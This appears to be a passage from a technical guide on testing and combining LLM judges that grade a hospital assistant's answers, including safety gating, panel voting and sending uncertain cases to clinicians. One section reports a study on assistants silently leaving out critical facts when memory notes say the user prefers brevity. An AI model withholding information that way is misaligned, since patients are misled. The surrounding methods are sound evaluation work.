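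### Rewriting the rubric

Rewriting the rubric takes little effort and can help if the judge and the clinicians interpret the old one differently. One shortcut is to have several judges grade the same answers, then rewrite the criteria they disagree about, without consulting people. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate criteria and rewrote up to half of the criteria in each dimension (at most five), starting with those the judges disagreed about most. The researchers used human labels only to evaluate the result.

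| Material | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Health answers (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue (USR) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset: a rank correlation called Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro-F1 for the health answers and Spearman's correlation for the dialogues. Only the gain of 0.069 met the standard Han and Kim set in advance. The judges agreed with each other more about the summaries, but their ratings came no closer to the experts' ratings. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was small. The health results are less informative because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

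Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest. For the summaries, this barely changed agreement among judges. But on all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones, by 0.007 to 0.022, though these differences could be due to chance.

The judges' disagreements alone don't show which interpretation people intended. If judges disagree about whether an answer "includes appropriate warnings," an editor that sees only those disagreements might count any general warning, when the clinicians meant a warning relevant to that patient. The judges would then agree on the wrong interpretation. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

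Some criteria are confusing because they are negative. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it had asked follow-up questions, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. The hospital could instead ask the judge "Does the answer request more information?" and have a program reverse the score. After any rewrite, the staff need to test the judge again on newly labeled answers.

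### Using a different evaluator for the failing dimension

The hospital can use different judges for different dimensions. Among the six judges compared earlier on consistency across languages, Gemma 3 27B failed the stricter pass marks only on cultural sensitivity, and GPT-4o-mini failed them only on safety, so together they would meet every mark. The staff would have to confirm the pair on new labels, because choosing the top scorer for each dimension favors judges that scored well by chance. Grading would also take two calls instead of one.

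The best judge for a dimension can depend on whether the judges see a reference answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' scores for models' plans for using software tools with those of a program that checked each plan against a correct one. QwQ-32B was closest to the program in 10 of 15 test conditions when the judges could see the correct plan, but in none when they couldn't. A reference answer also doesn't always fix a weak judge. Seeing the correct plan lowered agreement with the program by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4, which seemed to penalize plans that took the same steps in a different but workable order.

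Assigning dimensions separately fails if every candidate has the same weakness, as the three judges that missed escalating harm did. A program may then do better if a fixed rule can settle the question. For example, a program can compare a recommended dose with the approved maximum, but many qualities can't be reduced to such rules. Han and Kim's editor could assign criteria to four simple programs, which checked for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and overlapping words, but it found none of them suitable for any of the 75 criteria.

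Programs need testing too. A human annotator checked Verma and colleagues' program on 120 records and agreed with it 92.5% to 98.3% of the time on three dimensions. On the fourth, whether the plan gave each tool the right inputs, the annotator agreed only 82.5% of the time because the program penalized harmless extra inputs.

### Combining several judges

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge.

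Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges' errors overlap. Nine judges from seven model families labeled sentence pairs, for example by deciding whether one sentence followed from the other. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

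where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset, MNLI, ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
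| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The first three tests use sentence pairs, and in the fourth, judges choose the better of two answers. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the independent prediction. The comparison slightly favors the single judge, since Kohli identified it using the same labels. But with 1,000 items, its 6.5-point lead on SNLI is unlikely to be luck.

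A panel with few effective votes can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for e-commerce products, combined 21 judge configurations that amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel outperformed every member. Voting probably helps more when the members are about equally good, because weaker judges then can't outvote a much better one.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The hospital should measure the correlation on the dimension that failed, because judges that make different mistakes about clarity may all miss the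 same dangerous answers.

Shared instructions can also cause judges to make the same errors. Verma and colleagues' six judges together scored 79.5% on the hardest tasks when they had no correct plan to consult, compared with 79.8% for the best judge alone. The prompt for these tasks made full marks the default. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, the judges' average score rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans by the two weakest models, but by no more than 1 point on plans by the other three. A better prompt would therefore have removed some errors that combining the judges couldn't.

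### Averages, medians and single warnings

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies a different problem, judges that occasionally produce wildly wrong scores. For example, software may record a zero when it can't read a judge's reply. If two judges score an answer 4 and the third judge's score is recorded as 0, the average is 2.7. Averaging is the best method when errors scatter evenly around the right score, but it lets one malfunction distort the result.

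Their alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets of scores. With three judges and one dimension, it is the middle score, here 4. To test it, the researchers replaced 30% of the judges' sets of scores with random combinations of the highest and lowest possible scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, the typical error of one three-judge panel was about 1.45 with averaging and 1.18 with the geometric median. Without these artificial errors, the geometric median increased the typical error by at most 6.4%. Adding a fourth judge brought little further improvement.

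These simulated failures affected each judge separately, so they don't resemble a shared weakness. Suppose an answer deserves a 1 for safety and three judges give it 5, 5 and 1. The average is 3.7, but the median is 5. Using the median protects the hospital from one malfunctioning judge, but it also discounts a correct low score when only one judge detects a danger. For a safety gate, the staff could hold back any answer that at least one judge flags, if they can accept more false alarms.

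### A selection test that missed the weak dimension

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether AI assistants leave out important information when their stored notes describe the user as preferring short answers. Two judges decided which critical facts each answer contained and whether the assistant told the user that something was missing.

Cahyono had chosen the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, after a check on 40 old answers with 80 critical facts. Each judge matched another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 91% of the facts. With only 80 verdicts, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 96%, and Cahyono reports no comparison with human graders. The 91% doesn't measure how well the judges could tell whether an answer had disclosed an omission.

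In the full study, the judges agreed on 82% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed on disclosure 81% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.25. The disclosure figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Cahyono reported the problem and counted an omission as silent only if neither judge saw any disclosure.

Counting an omission as silent only when both judges find no disclosure reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose each judge independently overlooks 20% of real disclosures. Both will overlook only 4%, so the study will rarely count an omission as silent when the user was told about it. But if each judge also independently sees a disclosure in 20% of the answers that have none, the rule will miss 36% of silent omissions. The rule is reasonable for a study that wants to avoid exaggerating a problem. A hospital that wanted to catch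 silent omissions would need to count an omission as silent when either judge finds no disclosure, and it would need human labels to find out which judge was right when they disagreed.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

A judge that isn't reliable enough on every answer may be reliable on the answers it is sure about. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) turns this idea into a procedure for comparing pairs of answers:

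1. A cheap judge compares the two answers several times, each time after seeing examples of a different person's preferences. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. If not, a stronger judge repeats the process with its own threshold.
3. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The hospital would send these cases to clinicians.

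The staff set the thresholds with a sample of human labels. They start with a very high threshold and calculate an upper confidence bound on how often accepted verdicts disagree with people. Then they lower the threshold for as long as that bound stays within the limit, α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

The researchers tested the method on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs and reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo, judging every pair, never reached it. At a target of 95%, the method gave a verdict on only 28.9% of pairs. Newer judges should handle more cases, but at the 55.7% rate, a hospital with 500 comparisons a day would send about 220 to clinicians.

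The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* covers all accepted verdicts together, so it doesn't protect the weakest dimension or slice. Like high raw agreement, it can hold even if most accepted verdicts about drug doses are wrong.

The staff should therefore set a separate threshold for each dimension and, on the safety dimension, limit the share of unsafe answers that get through. This takes more labels, because the earlier minimum of 59 error-free cases for a 5% limit now applies to the accepted verdicts on each dimension. The minimum rises to 94 if the total risk of breaking the guarantee across six dimensions must stay at 5%. Unlike the admission test, this guarantee needs a correction for the number of dimensions, because bad luck on any one of them is enough to break it.

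Reviewing only the answers a judge is unsure about will also miss its confident mistakes. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Clinicians should therefore grade a random sample of the accepted answers as well as the doubtful ones. If the judge is weak only on a recognizable group of answers, such as those about drug doses, the simplest solution is to send that whole group to clinicians.

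### Correcting the totals

If the hospital only wants to know what share of the assistant's answers are safe, it may be able to use a judge that fails the admission test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the true share, θ, and the share that the judge marks safe, p:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here q₁ is the share of safe answers that the judge marks safe, and q₀ is the share of unsafe answers that it marks unsafe. Solving for θ gives

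θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7 as their example. If this judge marks 84% of the hospital's answers safe, the corrected share is

(0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers and the staff estimated its error rates from 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers. The formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 81% to 100%. If clinicians had instead labeled 200 random answers and found 90% safe, the interval would have been about 86% to 94%. With a judge this weak, the correction makes sense mainly when the staff already have the judge's error rates from an earlier test.

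Reusing old error rates is risky, however, because they can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 as a judge of answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, a modest mistake in the error rates changes the result a lot. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

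With few human labels, the estimated error rates can also be far off by chance. To limit this error, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to calculate a range for each rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability. If a judge catches 27 of 30 unsafe answers, for example, the range for its catch rate is about 81% to 94%. A program then finds the share of unsafe answers that best fits both the human labels and the judge's verdicts while keeping each rate within its range.

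In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, Shen and colleagues' method reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9%. Calculating separate limits for high-confidence and low-confidence answers from the judge reduced it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The estimate will be biased if the limits exclude the true rates, and the method handles only yes-or-no verdicts.

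These methods correct the total but not the individual verdicts. The hospital may learn that 10% of its assistant's answers are unsafe, but it still won't know which ones to hold back. The methods can therefore make a failing judge usable for reporting totals, but not for deciding which answers to release.

### Retesting and keeping a record

A judge that passes after repairs has passed only with one model version and one prompt, grading one system's answers. If the judge's model or prompt changes, the staff can run the new version on answers clinicians have already labeled. Only changed verdicts can affect its accuracy. If 20 of 675 safety verdicts change, 6 from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 8/675, or 1.2 percentage points. If another company hosts the model, the staff should repeat this check regularly, because the company may update the model without telling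 them.

Software changes can also affect whether a model's output follows the required format. When Han and Kim sent requests to a Google model in batches, the output broke the format in all 20 trials with one setting and followed it in all 20 with another.

If the assistant changes, the staff need to label new answers, because the old ones can't show how well the judge grades the new version. Fiedler's biology results show how much the quality of a judge's grading can differ, even between two models answering the same questions. The staff can start with the dimension the judge passed by the smallest margin.

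The admission record should let someone who wasn't involved in the decision see what the hospital approved and why. These entries are invented:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Exact model version, prompt version 7, settings and software |
| Approved use | Checking English answers from version 4 of the assistant before patients see them |
| Sent to clinicians | All answers about drug doses and any answer below the confidence threshold |
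| Not tested | Answers in Spanish; questions about children |
| Reference labels | Three clinicians; kappa of 0.74 with one another on safety |
| Safety result | Missed 3 of 200 unsafe answers; 95% upper bound of 3.8% against a limit of 5% |
| Other dimensions | Score, confidence bound, number of labels and pass mark for each |
| Earlier attempts | Prompts 5 and 6 failed on safety |
| Retest | After any change to the judge, prompt, software or assistant, and every three months |

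The earlier attempts belong in the record because each one gave the judge another chance to pass by luck.
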